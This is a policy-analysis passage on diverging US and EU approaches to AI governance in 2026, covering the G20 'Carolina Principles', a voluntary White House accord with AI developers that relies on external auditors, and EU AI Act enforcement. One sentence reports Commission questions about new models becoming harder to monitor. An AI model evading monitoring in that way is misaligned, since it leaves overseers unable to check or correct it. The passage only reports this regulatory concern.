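On 1 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, launched the "Carolina Principles" at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, urging governments not to create new rules or regulators for AI. A White House official said Washington would press this position ahead of the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the summit, and its proposed compact takes nearly the opposite position.

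The administration has chosen self-regulation at home. On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports.

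Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The companies therefore have no legal duty to keep their promises, although the text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said afterwards that ways to address the risks were "still under discussion".

None of the reported steps gives a foreign government access to a model. But the accord might help foreign regulators indirectly, because the Commission could use the AI Act to demand an auditor's report as evidence.

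The administration's public complaints about the EU in summer 2026 mostly concerned the DMA and Google's fine. No American official is known to have threatened retaliation specifically over the Commission's new power to order access to models. This may be because the Commission had so far only asked questions, and because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already agreed to outside evaluation under the Code of Practice. An order for a company's weights would probably get a much stronger reaction.

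The Commission says it will keep enforcing the Act. By late November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including some about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Virkkunen promised in the autumn to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

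European officials hope that the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, will make Washington easier to deal with. Jordan will lose his committee chairmanship in January, and the bills to shield American companies will probably stall. But the president will keep his powers over Section 301 tariffs, visas and export controls, and he has relied on those far more than on Congress.
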